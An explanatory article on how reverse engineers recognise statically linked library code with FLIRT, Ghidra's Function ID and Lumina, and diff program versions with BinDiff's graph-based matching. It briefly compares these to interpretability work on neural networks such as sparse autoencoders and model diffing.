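# Recognizing library code and diffing binaries, and the same methods applied to neural networks

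## Why analysts want to skip most of a program's code

Reverse engineering software means finding out what a compiled program does without its source code. Malware analysts do it because criminals rarely publish their source, and vulnerability researchers do it because most commercial software ships only in compiled form. The work is slow because an ordinary program contains hundreds or thousands of functions, and a person may need minutes or hours to understand each one. But somebody has already understood much of that code, because it comes from a public library or an earlier version of the same program. Library recognition compares the functions of an unknown program with a catalogue of known ones. Binary diffing compares two versions of a program and sets aside the code that hasn't changed. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks are now working on close counterparts of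 both methods.

### What compilation discards

Programmers give their functions and variables names that explain them. Once the compiler has translated the source code into machine instructions, the program no longer needs these names, because compiled code refers to everything by address. *No symbols?*, a guide by the security company Trellix to recovering lost function names, distinguishes a debug build, which keeps the names, from a stripped build, which omits them. Malware is usually stripped. According to CUJO AI's *Reverse Engineering Go Binaries with Ghidra*, malware writers do this to make the file smaller and harder to analyze.

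A small function in the language C shows what goes missing:

```c
int store_name(char *dest, const char *name)
{
    if (strlen(name) > 31)
        return -1;
    strcpy(dest, name);
    return 0;
}
```

It copies a name into a space with room for 32 characters, one of them the end marker, and refuses a name that is too long. The functions `strlen`, which measures a text, and `strcpy`, which copies it, come from the C standard library. A disassembler turns the bytes of the compiled program back into readable instructions. For a stripped program that carries its own copy of the library, the listing would look roughly like this:

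```
FUN_00401136:
    push  rbp             ; block 1
    push  rbx
    sub   rsp, 8
    mov   rbp, rdi
    mov   rbx, rsi
    mov   rdi, rsi
    call  FUN_0040a2c0
    cmp   rax, 31
    ja    LAB_0040115f
    mov   rsi, rbx        ; block 2
    mov   rdi, rbp
    call  FUN_0040a310
    xor   eax, eax
    jmp   LAB_00401164
LAB_0040115f:
    mov   eax, -1         ; block 3
LAB_00401164:
    add   rsp, 8          ; block 4
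    pop   rbx
    pop   rbp
    ret
```

A decompiler goes one step further and reconstructs something like C:

```c
int FUN_00401136(long param_1, long param_2)
{
    ulong uVar1 = FUN_0040a2c0(param_2);
    if (uVar1 < 32) {
        FUN_0040a310(param_1, param_2);
        return 0;
    }
    return -1;
}
```

The logic is all there, but the tool has made up every name from an address or a counter, so a reader must open `FUN_0040a2c0` and read it to find out that it measures a text. These names follow the style of Ghidra, the US National Security Agency's free reverse-engineering program. Other tools write `sub_401234`, an example from the documentation for *ASSEMBLAGE-DEEPHISTORY* (2026), a dataset of compiled programs. According to the same documentation, functions that a program imports from a separate library file, such as `malloc`, keep their names because the operating system needs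 them to make the connection. Real decompiler output therefore often mixes invented and original names. In one line printed in *Behavioral Containment* (2026), the tool invented the variable name `ppcVar3`, while `xmlFree` is the real name of a function in a well-known library.

Stripping can also obscure where functions begin. CUJO AI counted 1,790 functions in a compiled Go "hello world" program, but Ghidra found only 1,139 of them after the program was stripped. Compilers also inline small functions, which means they paste a function's body into each place that calls it and may then drop the original. In ExeBench, a large collection of C functions taken from public projects, 36.3% are marked `static` or `inline`, which leaves the compiler free to do this. *ExeBench-FHD* (2026) reports that 62% of those leave no code of their own at a high optimization setting. `store_name` could easily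 disappear this way if its author had marked it `static`. One function in the source may therefore have several counterparts in the binary, or none, which limits any method that matches function to function.

### A program as two kinds of graph

The comments in the disassembly mark the function's four basic blocks. A basic block is a run of instructions that execution enters only at the top and leaves only at the bottom. By the usual convention, a call does not end a block, because execution comes back to the next instruction. Block 1 ends in a conditional jump, which leads to block 3 if the name is too long and otherwise falls through to block 2. Both then lead to block 4. The function's control-flow graph consists of these four blocks, drawn as boxes, and the four arrows between them. The call graph has a box for every function in the program and an arrow for every call. `store_name` has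 arrows to `strlen` and `strcpy`, and each function that calls `store_name` has an arrow to it.

Flake (2005) argued in *Compare, Port, Navigate*, a talk to security researchers, that most of a program's logic is visible in these two graphs. Adding a single `if` changes a control-flow graph, and replacing `strcpy` with the length-limited `strncpy` changes the call graph. The exact instructions are a much less stable guide, since a few new lines of source can lead the compiler to use different registers throughout a function. However, comparing graphs misses some changes, and Flake included changed constants and buffer sizes among them. Deleting the length check from `store_name` would collapse its four blocks into one, but raising the limit from 31 to 63 would leave both graphs unchanged, even though a long name would then overrun its space in memory.

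### How much of a program is library code

When a program uses a library through dynamic linking, the library stays in a separate file, which the operating system loads when the program starts. With static linking, the build tools copy the library's code into the program file, where nothing marks it as distinct from the author's code. A statically linked program is easy to distribute because it runs on machines that lack the library, but the analyst has far more code to sort through.

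The classic figures come from *IDA F.L.I.R.T. Technology*, by Hex-Rays, the company behind the disassembler IDA. With one compiler, "Hello, world!" contains 58 library functions and one function written by the programmer. Hex-Rays called that example artificial, but it also reports that real programs contain an average of 50% library functions. These figures date from the 1990s and describe C and C++ programs of that time.

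Programs written in newer languages tend to contain more library code. Every Go program includes its own runtime, the supporting code that manages memory and similar tasks, and Google Cloud gives this as a major reason why Go programs are larger than equivalent ones in C. In *Behind Python* (2026), the same benchmarks came to about 34 kilobytes in C, 373 in Rust and 2,500 in Go. Rust links Rust libraries statically by default. *Rust Coreutils* (2026), which describes a rewrite of the basic Unix commands, reports that about a hundred of them take up 172 MiB when installed as separate programs, most of it duplicated code. Without the duplication, they take up 14 MiB.

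For an analyst, the number of functions matters more than the number of bytes. Microsoft's *Unveiling RIFT* (2025) compares two versions of a small program that downloads a file. The C++ version had fewer than 100 functions and the Rust version almost 10,000. Part of the gap arose because Microsoft linked the C++ version dynamically, which left its library code outside the file. In *Coding Malware in Fancy Programming Languages for Fun and Profit* (2025), Apostolopoulos, Koutsokostas and colleagues wrote a tiny program that only placed ready-made machine code in memory and started it. They built it in dozens of languages and recorded which functions ran.

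| Language (compiler) | Functions in the file | Functions that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly (YASM) | 5 | 5 |
| C (gcc) | 79 | 13 |
| Rust (rustc) | 337 | 36 |
| C (Microsoft) | 436 | 47 |
| Go | 1,616 | 439 |
| JavaScript (Deno) | 81,792 | 1,717 |

Here the Rust figure is lower than that of one of the C compilers and far below 10,000, probably because this program didn't need the networking and encryption libraries that a downloader needs. The amount of code an analyst faces therefore doesn't depend on the language alone.

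Library code can make up more than half of a program. *RustGo* (2026) reports that in one Rust program, built around the web-protocol parser httparse, the standard library accounts for 19,218 of 31,020 basic blocks, or 62%, not counting third-party libraries. Trellix examined qBit, a data-stealing program written in Go. Ghidra initially showed 2,016 functions, none with its real name, and Trellix matched 1,169 of them, or 58%, to the Go runtime. The attacker's share must be well below the remaining 42%, because qBit's leaked source code shows that it also uses a public library for which Trellix had prepared no signatures.

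The proportion of library code varies widely with the kind of program. Cozzi (2020), in *Binary Analysis for Linux and IoT Malware*, found that the author's own code made up more than half of the functions in the Python interpreter, about 5% of the 6,571 functions in a common remote-login server, and less than 5% in Mirai, malware that infects household devices. In programs for industrial controllers, *PLC-BinX* (2026) counts an average of two or three functions of control logic per program and 396 to 1,222 runtime functions, depending on the platform, so the part an investigator wants is under 1% of the whole. The old average of 50% is too low for much of what malware analysts now open, particularly on Linux, where Cozzi cites studies in which more than 80% of malware samples were statically linked.

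### Two ways to save attention

An analyst new to a program can skip the functions that match a catalogue of library code. To build the catalogue, someone collects libraries whose function names are known and computes a signature for each function, which is a compact description used to recognize it elsewhere. The analyst then searches the new program for matches. Hex-Rays' FLIRT, which recognizes library functions by their bytes, works this way. In the listing above, two matches would rename `FUN_0040a2c0` to `strlen` and `FUN_0040a310` to `strcpy`, making the purpose of the function that calls them nearly obvious.

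If the analyst has an earlier version of the program, they can instead skip the code that has not changed. Flake, whose tool BinDiff matches two versions as graphs, pointed out that an author can make a small change and recompile in moments, but this leaves all the analyst's notes from the previous version attached to the wrong addresses. Matching the versions lets the analyst carry the notes over and read only the changes. Matching can also replace a catalogue. If a device appears to contain OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, the analyst can compile OpenSSL with its names intact, compare the two programs and copy the names across.

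Which code an analyst can skip depends on the purpose of the work. An analyst who wants to know what a piece of malware does can ignore its encryption library, but one looking for vulnerabilities may want to read it. As Flake observed, many parts of a program call a library function, so an attacker is more likely to be able to reach a flaw in it.

### Two kinds of error

Both approaches can miss a match or report a false one. When a tool misses a match, a known or unchanged function stays unlabelled, and the analyst wastes time reading it. A false match is more harmful because it treats two different pieces of code as the same, so the analyst may skip a function that should have been read because it has a reassuring name. Cozzi warned that a tool comparing statically linked programs may pair a function written by the program's author with a library function and transfer the wrong name.

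Hex-Rays decided early that a false match was worse than a missed one, and designed its method to avoid false matches. Its documentation gives the example of a five-instruction function that only returns zero. Many unrelated functions compile to the same bytes, so a signature would give them all the same name, and it is safer to leave them unnamed. Microsoft describes a similar trade-off in RIFT, its tool for Rust malware, which uses both signatures and diffing. Signatures seldom produce a false match, but they are strict and work poorly unless the analyst can obtain the right compiler and library versions. Diffing finds some of the matches that signatures miss, but it produces more false matches and can take hours.

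The terms "false positive" and "false negative" swap meanings between the two approaches. For Hex-Rays, a false positive is a function wrongly identified as a known one, but for Flake, who was looking for changes, it is a reported change that is not real, which means the tool missed a match. "False match" and "missed match" mean the same thing in both settings. A tool that looks only at the two graphs would produce a false match when the limit is raised from 31 to 63, because it would declare the function unchanged.

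### Neural networks have no readable source either

A neural network is a long calculation done in layers. Its weights are the numbers set by training, often billions of them, and its activations are the intermediate results it computes for a particular input. The training program may be readable, but it specifies how to adjust the weights, not what calculation they end up performing. Unlike a stripped binary, a trained network never had source code that described its calculation.

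A single neuron, meaning one entry in a layer's activations, is often a poor unit to study, though it is the obvious one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that one neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over several of them, which is called superposition. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activations that stand for a recognizable property of the input, such as the presence of an acronym. A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation.

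The sparse autoencoder is a common tool for finding features. It is a small second network that takes a list of activations x and, in a typical version, computes

a = ReLU(Ex + b) and x′ = Da + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. The list a is much longer than x. Training minimizes ‖x − x′‖² + λ∑aᵢ, with the columns of D held to a fixed length so that the network cannot shrink the second term by rescaling. The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second rewards a copy that uses few nonzero entries. Each entry, or latent, is meant to correspond to one feature, and the matching column of D gives its direction.

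The result is an approximation. Ameisen and colleagues used a related tool that approximates the calculation inside a layer. When they replaced the corresponding parts of an 18-layer language model with their largest version, the most likely next word fragment stayed the same on half of the test prompts.

Developers seldom train a network from scratch for each purpose. Instead, they fine-tune a base model by continuing its training on narrower data, which slightly changes almost all of its weights. Comparing the two versions is similar to comparing two builds of a program, where most of the differing bytes mean nothing. One response is model diffing, which compares the two networks' internals or outputs. Since 2024, researchers have used crosscoders for this, which are sparse autoencoders trained on both models at once. The counterpart of the library catalogue would be a collection of circuits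 that recur across networks, so that an explanation worked out for one model could be reused for the next.

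## FLIRT and the recognition of library functions by their bytes, since 1996

FLIRT (Fast Library Identification and Recognition Technology) first appeared in IDA 3.6 in 1996, according to Hex-Rays' *Unveiling IDA Pro 9.0*. Hex-Rays decided against the simplest way to recognize library functions by their bytes, which was to ship the libraries with IDA and search each program for copies. All the versions of all the libraries would have filled tens of gigabytes, when few users could spare even hundreds of megabytes, and other companies held the copyright to the libraries.

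### Why a checksum is not enough

A checksum is a short number computed from a longer run of bytes, and changing any of those bytes almost always changes the checksum. Some of a library function's bytes depend on where the function and its neighbours end up in the finished program, so its checksum can differ between programs. A catalogue therefore needs more than each function's name, length and checksum to recognize it.

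Suppose that `store_name`, the example function from the previous section, belonged to a library. The compiler encodes its call to `strlen` as the byte E8 followed by four bytes that give the distance to `strlen`. It can't know this distance when it compiles the library, so it writes zeros and adds an entry to a relocation table. The linker, which joins compiled pieces into one program, reads the table later and fills in the distance:

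```
in the library file                         E8 00 00 00 00
in the program listed earlier               E8 76 91 00 00
in a program with strlen 4,096 bytes on     E8 76 A1 00 00
```

The function is the same in all three cases, but its checksum differs each time. Hex-Rays calls the bytes that change "variant bytes". The linker doesn't fill in all of them, because some references aren't resolved until the operating system loads the program.

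### From 32 bytes to a name

FLIRT describes each function by a pattern, which consists of the function's first 32 bytes with a wildcard in place of every variant byte. For `store_name` the pattern would be:

```
55 53 48 83 EC 08 48 89 FD 48 89 F3 48 89 F7 E8
.. .. .. .. 48 83 F8 1F 77 0F 48 89 DE 48 89 EF
```

The dots are wildcards for the distance to `strlen`. The byte 1F in the second line is the length limit of 31, written in hexadecimal. Raising the limit to 63 would change this byte to 3F, and the pattern would no longer match, although the function's two graphs would stay the same. If a function is shorter than 32 bytes, wildcards fill the rest of its pattern.

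IDA tests every byte of the program's code as a possible start of a library function. Comparing each position with thousands of patterns in turn would take too long, so FLIRT arranges the patterns in a tree that stores shared beginnings only once. Hex-Rays illustrates this with four functions from a library for DOS, shortened here:

```
55 8B EC
    0E FF 76 04 ...           _registerbgidriver
    1E
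        07 8A 66 04 ...       _biosdisk
        B4
            1A C5 56 04 ...   _setdta
            2F CD 21 06 ...   _findfirst
```

The first three bytes are the two instructions that C compilers of that time put at the start of a typical function. If the next byte in the program is 0E, IDA can drop three of the four candidates. If it is neither 0E nor 1E, IDA can drop all four. The number of comparisons at each position grows only logarithmically with the number of functions in the tree, so doubling the number of functions adds few comparisons.

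Often 32 bytes are not enough. The functions `_chmod` and `_access`, which change and check a file's permissions, have the same pattern in one of the libraries that Hex-Rays examined. FLIRT therefore adds a checksum after all, but only over a stretch that contains no variant bytes. It starts at byte 33 and stops before the next variant byte. The checksum is a CRC16, which treats the bytes as a polynomial M(x) whose coefficients are the individual bits, and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed polynomial G(x) of degree 16:

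R(x) = M(x)·x¹⁶ mod G(x).

The remainder fits into 16 bits, so two unrelated pieces of code have about one chance in 65,536 of sharing it. The signature file records both the checksum and the number of bytes it covers, which is 20 for `_chmod` and 18 for `_access`. IDA computes the CRC16 of the same number of bytes in the unknown program and compares it with the recorded checksum.

The checksum stops at the next variant byte, so how much it covers varies between functions. In `store_name`, byte 33 is the E8 that opens the call to `strcpy`, and the variant bytes start right after it. The checksum would cover only that one byte and leave everything after the call unchecked.

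### Functions with the same bytes

Sometimes two functions have the same pattern and the same checksum. Hex-Rays gives the example of `_tolower` and `_toupper`, which convert a letter to lower or upper case. Their checksums cover only three bytes, which are the same in both functions. FLIRT then looks for a later position where the functions differ. It finds one at offset 47 (32 for the pattern, 3 for the checksum and 12 more), where `_tolower` has the byte 00 and `_toupper` has FF. The signature file records the position and the two values.

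The functions `_strlwr` and `_strupr` do the same conversion for a whole text, and they have no such position. Translated back into instructions, the bytes in their shared pattern contain this loop:

```
8A 04       mov   al, [si]            ; read a character
98          cbw
50          push  ax
E8 .. ..    call  (variant)           ; _tolower or _toupper
83 C4 02    add   sp, 2
88 04       mov   [si], al            ; write the result back
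46          inc   si
80 3C 00    cmp   byte ptr [si], 0    ; end of the text?
75 EE       jnz   (start of loop)
```

`_strupr` and `_strlwr` differ only in which function they call, and FLIRT replaces the address of that function with wildcards. So it also stores the called function's name. At offset 17, where the address begins, `_strupr` must refer to `_toupper` and `_strlwr` must refer to `_tolower`.

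This makes the order of recognition important. If IDA reaches `_strlwr` before it has named `_tolower`, it has to postpone the decision to a later pass. The extra passes take little time because only a few places in a program need them. But errors can spread from a function to its callers. If IDA never recognizes `_tolower`, perhaps because it is so short, it may also fail to recognize `_strlwr`. Some library functions consist of a single call or jump to another function, so IDA can recognize them only by identifying that other function. Borland's C++ library for the OS/2 operating system contained 20 such functions, including important ones such as `read` and `write`.

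Other functions are impossible to tell apart. `_remove` and `_unlink` have the same pattern:

```
55 8B EC 1E B4 41 C5 56 06 CD 21 1F 72 04 33 C0
EB 04 50 E8 .. .. 5D CB .. .. .. .. .. .. .. ..
```

The library offers its function for deleting a file under two names, `remove` from the C standard and `unlink` from Unix. Both versions call DOS operation 41 (hexadecimal), and their code refers to the same names. Hex-Rays calls such a case a collision. The choice hardly matters to an analyst here, because either name describes the function correctly. It matters more in another Hex-Rays example, where two classes in a C++ library have identical code for setting up an object, and the wrong name would suggest that the program uses a class it may not contain. Hex-Rays remarked that only artificial intelligence could resolve collisions, and left them to the person who builds the signature file.

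### Why FLIRT leaves some functions unnamed

FLIRT's designers considered a false match worse than a missed one, so FLIRT does not try to recognize functions shorter than four bytes unless they refer to something with a name. If a short function does contain such a reference, the signature must include it, even though IDA will sometimes miss the function as a result. Hex-Rays made a special case of the C functions that test whether a character is a letter, a digit and so on. They are very short, but they all look up the character in the same table, which FLIRT identifies by its CRC16.

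The same preference led Hex-Rays to make a separate signature file for each compiler. Functions from different compilers' libraries can look alike by accident, and IDA can't confuse them if it loads only one of the files. To choose the file, IDA examines the program's entry point, where execution begins. The code there comes from the compiler's library and prepares the program before the author's `main` function starts. IDA identifies the compiler by matching this code against a small set of startup signatures. The signature file also contains instructions for finding `main` from the startup code, which Hex-Rays had to write by hand for each compiler.

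Hex-Rays reported that, in a test on a "Hello, world!" program, FLIRT made no false matches and recognized every library function except one, which consisted of a single jump. This shows only that the method works under good conditions, because the test used one tiny program and the company had signatures for its compiler.

Other developers also found that short functions were the main source of false matches. *Generic Detection and Annotations of the Statically Linked Code* (Ďurfina and Kolář, 2013) describes a similar recognizer, built for a decompiler at Brno University of Technology. It uses 256-bit patterns, as long as FLIRT's, but requires at least 128 fixed bits, or 16 bytes, because a lower limit produced too many false matches. Code as short as the 14-byte `_setdta` in the tree above would therefore get no signature. The article also describes an earlier method from dcc, a decompiler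 for DOS programs, whose signatures contained the first 23 bytes of a function. dcc used the byte F4, the instruction that halts the processor, as its wildcard because real programs hardly ever contain it.

A name alone doesn't tell a decompiler what kind of data a function takes and returns, and FLIRT originally made no attempt to supply this. Ďurfina and Kolář added it from the library's header files, the part of a library that declares its functions for other programmers. Once someone had also entered suitable names for the values by hand, their decompiler could print

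```c
file = fopen("a.txt", mode);
```

where it had previously printed

```c
var_8a9d = fopen("a.txt", arg_8a9b);
```

### Building a signature file

Anyone who has a compiled library can make signatures for it. Hex-Rays' *Generate FLIRT signatures from libraries* describes two stages. First, a parser reads the library and writes a text file with one pattern per function, along with the function's name and the references it makes. Then a second program, `sigmake`, combines the patterns into a tree and writes the signature file that IDA loads. Each library format needs its own parser, such as `pelf` for Linux libraries and `pcf` for Windows ones, but `sigmake` works with the output of all of them.

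When `sigmake` finds a collision, it lists the functions in an exclusion file. The user can put a plus sign before the name to keep, or a minus sign to have the name appear only as a comment in IDA. If the user marks nothing in a group, `sigmake` leaves out all of its functions. In *Plugin focus*, a guest article from the security group Cisco Talos, Unterbrink recommends deleting the comment lines at the top of the exclusion file and running `sigmake` again, which gets rid of every collision. By Hex-Rays' rules, none of the colliding functions will then get a name, so this shortcut produces missed matches rather than false ones, in keeping with the original design.

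A library is usually 100 to 500 times as large as its signature file. According to Hex-Rays, the signature file for version 2.x of Microsoft Foundation Classes (MFC), a large C++ library for Windows programs, contained 33,634 function names and took up 2.5 megabytes. Compression reduced it to 700 kilobytes, or about 21 bytes per function. Names make up about 95% of a typical signature file.

### What breaks a signature

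Wildcards allow for changed addresses, but any other change in the covered bytes prevents a match. Unterbrink points out that the same OpenSSL function can have different bytes depending on the compiler, its version and settings, and the library's version. Nobody can prepare signatures for every combination. A malware author who chooses unusual settings, perhaps just to make the program smaller, can leave the analyst with thousands of unnamed library functions.

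Linkers cause trouble too, because some of them rewrite instructions as well as filling in addresses. In 16-bit programs, a call to a distant function took five bytes and began with 9A. If the function turned out to be nearby, a linker could replace this instruction with three others that also took up five bytes:

```
9A .. .. .. ..    call  far ptr xxx

90                nop
0E                push  cs
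E8 .. ..          call  near ptr xxx
```

The program behaves as before, but the byte 9A, which the pattern treated as fixed, is gone. Link-time optimization, which many current compilers offer, changes much more. It delays part of compilation until all the pieces of the program are together, so the compiler can reshape library functions to suit the program. Inlining also defeats FLIRT, because an inlined function no longer has a beginning at which a match could start. Packing defeats it completely. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and restores it in memory when it runs, and Ďurfina and Kolář note that applying signatures to the packed file is pointless.

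Unterbrink's own problem was Nim, a programming language whose compiler first translates a program into C. Unterbrink compiled Nim's runtime library for use with `sigmake`, made signatures from it and applied them to a short test program built with the same compiler settings. IDA still recognized far too few functions. It didn't even name `echoBinSafe`, which prints text, although that function's signature was in the file. The library version of the function set up its working memory differently and made additional calls, including one that stops two threads from running the same code at once. The compiler produced different bytes from the same source code and settings because it was building a library rather than a program.

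Rust and Go raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Rust's build tool normally downloads third-party libraries as source code and compiles them again for each project, with that project's settings. Much Rust code is also generic, which means that the programmer writes a function once for many types of data and the compiler produces a separate version for each type the program uses. A sorting function may therefore have one version for numbers and another for a kind of record that appears only in that program, and no signature file prepared in advance can contain the second version. Go's tools also compile libraries from source, so the bytes depend on the version of Go. Go is easier for analysts in one respect, because its programs normally keep a table of function names even after stripping, and an author who wants to hide the names has to scramble that table as well.

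### Getting signatures for the right build

The usual remedy is to find out how the program's author built it and then repeat the build. Unterbrink suggests looking for version numbers in the program's text, or for functions that appeared only in certain releases of a library. Analysts can also compile several versions of the library and use a diffing tool such as Diaphora to find which one most resembles the program.

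For Nim, Unterbrink wrote a script that reads about a dozen of the standard library's source files and generates programs that call the functions in them. The programs do nothing useful and would probably fail if run, but they only have to compile, so that the compiler produces each library function in the same form as in an ordinary program. A second script then collects patterns from the compiled pieces. The first script took more than a week to write because Nim's grammar is complicated.

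Analysts can also make signatures from their own earlier work. Hex-Rays' *Makesig* describes an IDA plugin that exports the functions an analyst has named in one program as a signature file, which IDA can then apply to the program's next version. FLIRT can partly replace a diffing tool this way, but only if the compiler settings changed little between versions, and it doesn't report what changed in a function that no longer matches. IDA also labels the matched functions as library functions, whoever wrote them, because their names came from a signature file.

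For Rust, Hex-Rays' *Introducing IDA 9.1* announced that IDA could detect which version of Rust had produced a program and create signatures for that version on demand. Microsoft's RIFT does the same and also covers third-party libraries. Rust programs often contain the paths of source files, which they print in error messages, and these paths identify the exact compiler version and the libraries used. RIFT extracts this information, downloads the same compiler and libraries, compiles them, and uses the result for FLIRT signatures and diffing. If a program's author removes the paths, RIFT lacks the information it starts from.

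Hex-Rays has meanwhile tried to prepare signatures for as many versions as possible, and its *FLIRT Signature Bundle* lists what the collection covers. In September 2024 it included Go 1.10 to 1.23 but only five Rust versions, 1.77 to 1.81. The bundle for IDA 9.3 extended this to Rust 1.8.0 through 1.93.1 and Go up to 1.26.0. It also covers common C and C++ libraries on Windows and on Ubuntu and Debian Linux, for processors ranging from those in ordinary PCs to those in mainframes. The Rust entries are versions of the language, so recognizing a program's third-party Rust libraries still requires a tool like RIFT.

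The original plan was to use one signature file, for the compiler that IDA had identified. With so many files, choosing the right one became a separate task. IDA Feeds, described in Hex-Rays' *Overview*, tries every signature file in a folder on the program, suggests those that match and lets the user apply them together. Hex-Rays recommends it for programs whose libraries the analyst doesn't know. Trying thousands of files makes accidental matches more likely, and the overview gives no error rate. An analyst who applies the suggestions in bulk should at least check that the libraries and versions they imply could plausibly occur together in one program.

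### FLIRT 2.0 and the names of helpers and data

The original FLIRT used the references in a function only to identify that function. According to Hex-Rays, the new signature format in FLIRT 2.0, version 11, records the references that each library function makes. Once IDA has recognized a function, it can also follow the same references in the program and name the code and data they point to.

If `store_name` were a library function with a signature in the new format, a match would also name `strlen` and `strcpy`, even if neither had its own signature. This helps most with functions that are too short or too common to recognize by their bytes, which can now get their names from a longer function that calls them. FLIRT 2.0 also names the library's variables, tables and texts, whereas the original covered only code. However, a false match could now cause more errors, because IDA might misname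 everything the misidentified function refers to.

Format 11 also changes how FLIRT handles processors such as ARM and RISC-V. On a PC, the address in a call takes up whole bytes, so a wildcard can cover it exactly. A call on a 64-bit ARM processor has 32 bits, of which 6 identify the instruction and 26 give the distance to the called function. The two parts share a byte, so a wildcard over every byte that contains part of the distance would also hide the bits that identify the instruction. Hex-Rays states that its parsers now record relocations on such processors bit by bit. Ďurfina and Kolář had already written their patterns in bits in 2013, with a dot for each variable bit, so that one tool could serve different processors.

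FLIRT 2.0 arrived later than Hex-Rays expected. The company's announcement *IDA 9.3 Beta is Live!* listed it for the first beta of IDA 9.3, with signatures only for Windows programs on 64-bit ARM, but the release notes for *IDA 9.3 Beta* postponed the new signatures to a later beta. In its plans for the year, Hex-Rays (2026) still described FLIRT 2.0 as unfinished and promised it for IDA 9.4. The Hex-Rays overview now lists IDA 9.5 as the version that introduced it.

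IDA 9.5 can still load old signatures, but they contain no list of references and so can't name anything beyond the function they match. Converting an old file to format 11 doesn't add the list, because that information is only in the library. Someone has to find the library again, run the parser on it and rebuild the file. Hex-Rays has done this for Microsoft's current C and C++ runtime libraries and has made new signatures for glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. IDA 9.4 and earlier versions can't read format 11 files.

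### Function ID and Lumina

Ghidra's built-in recognizer, Function ID, handles variant bytes by working with instructions. It computes two hashes over the whole body of a function, which serve the same purpose as checksums. The first includes the type of each instruction and the registers it uses but ignores the values of constants. The second also includes constants, unless they look like addresses. Neither hash changes when the linker moves the function or the functions it calls.

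Function ID hashes the whole function, while FLIRT uses 32 bytes and a checksum. If someone changed the last few instructions of `store_name`, FLIRT could still recognize it, but both of Function ID's hashes would normally change. This protects Function ID against false matches between functions that begin alike, but it also means that a small difference anywhere in a long function causes a missed match. If someone instead raised the limit from 31 to 63, FLIRT's pattern would no longer fit, but Function ID's first hash would stay the same and could still produce a match, although the second would change.

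Like FLIRT, Function ID has trouble with short functions. It scores each match mainly by the number of instructions and ignores matches below a threshold. It also checks which functions a candidate calls and which functions call it, so it can distinguish functions with identical bodies. Users can build their own Function ID databases from programs they have already analyzed, much as they can with FLIRT.

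With Lumina, another Hex-Rays service, IDA hashes each function, leaving out the parts that vary with its address, and sends the hashes to a server. The server returns names, comments and type information that other users have uploaded for functions with the same hash. An analyst doesn't need to obtain the library or work out how the author compiled it if another user has already uploaded information about the same compiled function. In Unterbrink's Nim test, IDA did not recognize all of the startup functions on its own, but he reports that Lumina usually identifies `NimMain`, from which an analyst can find the author's code in a few steps.

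A FLIRT file made from a library contains names chosen by the library's developers, while the names in Lumina come from users, who may have guessed or made a mistake. A wrong name can reach everyone who opens a program with the same function. Lumina also requires analysts to send hashes of their programs, even confidential ones, to an outside server. For organizations unwilling to do this, Hex-Rays sells a private version that shares names only among their own staff. Lumina still depends on an exact hash, so it does not recognize a rebuilt function if even one instruction differs. Hex-Rays is adding approximate matching in a separate product, the IDA Knowledge Engine.

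## BinDiff and the matching of program versions as graphs, since 1999

Programmers have long had tools that compare two versions of a source file line by line. Tools that compare compiled programs appeared around 1999, at first for purposes other than reverse engineering. Zheng Wang, Ken Pierce and Scott McFarling wrote BMAT, which matched the functions of an old and a new build so that developers could reuse their measurements of which code ran most often. BMAT could use function names, since developers have them for both builds. In the same year, Brenda Baker, Udi Manber and Robert Muth compared executables so that vendors could send customers smaller updates containing only the differences.

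An analyst usually has no symbol names and wants a short list of meaningful changes. Thomas Dullien, who also publishes as Halvar Flake, developed BinDiff for this purpose. In *Structural Comparison of Executable Objects* (2004), Flake objected that the earlier methods report many irrelevant differences when the compiler chooses different registers or reorders instructions.

### Why recompiled code looks different

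A compiler may translate the same source code differently after a change elsewhere in the program. Part of `store_name` could come out in these two ways:

```
old build                       new build
    mov   rbx, rsi                  mov   r12, rsi
    mov   rdi, rsi                  mov   rdi, rsi
    call  strlen                    call  strlen
    cmp   rax, 31                   cmp   rax, 31
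    ja    too_long                  jbe   copy
    mov   rsi, rbx                  mov   eax, -1
    ...                             ...
```

Both builds behave identically. The new one keeps the name's address in the register `r12` instead of `rbx`. It also tests for "at most 31" instead of "more than 31", so the two blocks that follow have changed places, which is known as branch inversion. According to Flake's slides (2004), also titled *Structural Comparison of Executable objects*, blocks growing in one function can cause a branch inversion in an unrelated one. Adding a field to a record affects even more code, because it shifts the offset in every instruction that accesses a later field.

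Todd Sabin had already used graphs to look for changes. Sabin's method started at the entry points of both programs and paired blocks that contained the same instructions. Where it found no such pair, it reported a change. According to Flake, it marked 3 to 5% of all instructions as changed. In a program of 100,000 instructions, an analyst would have to check 3,000 to 5,000, most of which do the same as before.

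### Three numbers for each function

Flake ignored nearly all of the instructions and treated a program as a graph of graphs: a call graph whose nodes are control-flow graphs. An exact comparison of two such structures would take far too long, so Flake reduced each function to three numbers:

- α, the number of basic blocks
- β, the number of arrows between those blocks
- γ, the number of calls to other functions

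The triple for `store_name` is (4, 4, 2). Before counting, Flake's program merges blocks separated only by an unconditional jump, because Microsoft's linker often split a block into several.

A function in the old version matches one in the new version if both have the same triple and no other function in either version has it. These first, reliable pairs are called fixed points. Large functions often have a unique triple, but many short ones share a triple such as (1, 0, 0). For each matched pair, the algorithm then compares only the functions that the two call. A triple that occurs fifty times in the whole program may occur just once among five callees, so this step produces new matches. The algorithm repeats the step with the new matches until it finds no more.

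In *Graph-based comparison of Executable Objects* (2005), Dullien and Rolles generalized the method to use any criterion that narrows down the candidates, such as whether two functions refer to the same text, are both recursive, or have the same number of callers. They called such a criterion a property. A separate rule, the selector, then picks a match from the remaining candidates. Their selector treats the triples as points in space and chooses the nearest one, or none if two tie for nearest. They searched callers as well as callees, alternating between the two.

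### From the first fixed point to the last match

Consider a program of six functions, in which the vendor has added a single `if` to `pack`. Indentation shows which function calls which:

```
                        old version     new version
main                    (5, 6, 2)       (5, 6, 2)
    load                (3, 3, 1)       (3, 3, 1)
        parse           (8, 11, 1)      (8, 11, 1)
            trim        (1, 0, 0)       (1, 0, 0)
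    save                (3, 3, 1)       (3, 3, 1)
        pack            (1, 0, 0)       (3, 3, 0)
```

The function names are included for the reader, because the tool has only the triples and the calls. `main` and `parse` are the only functions whose triple occurs exactly once in each version, so they become the fixed points.

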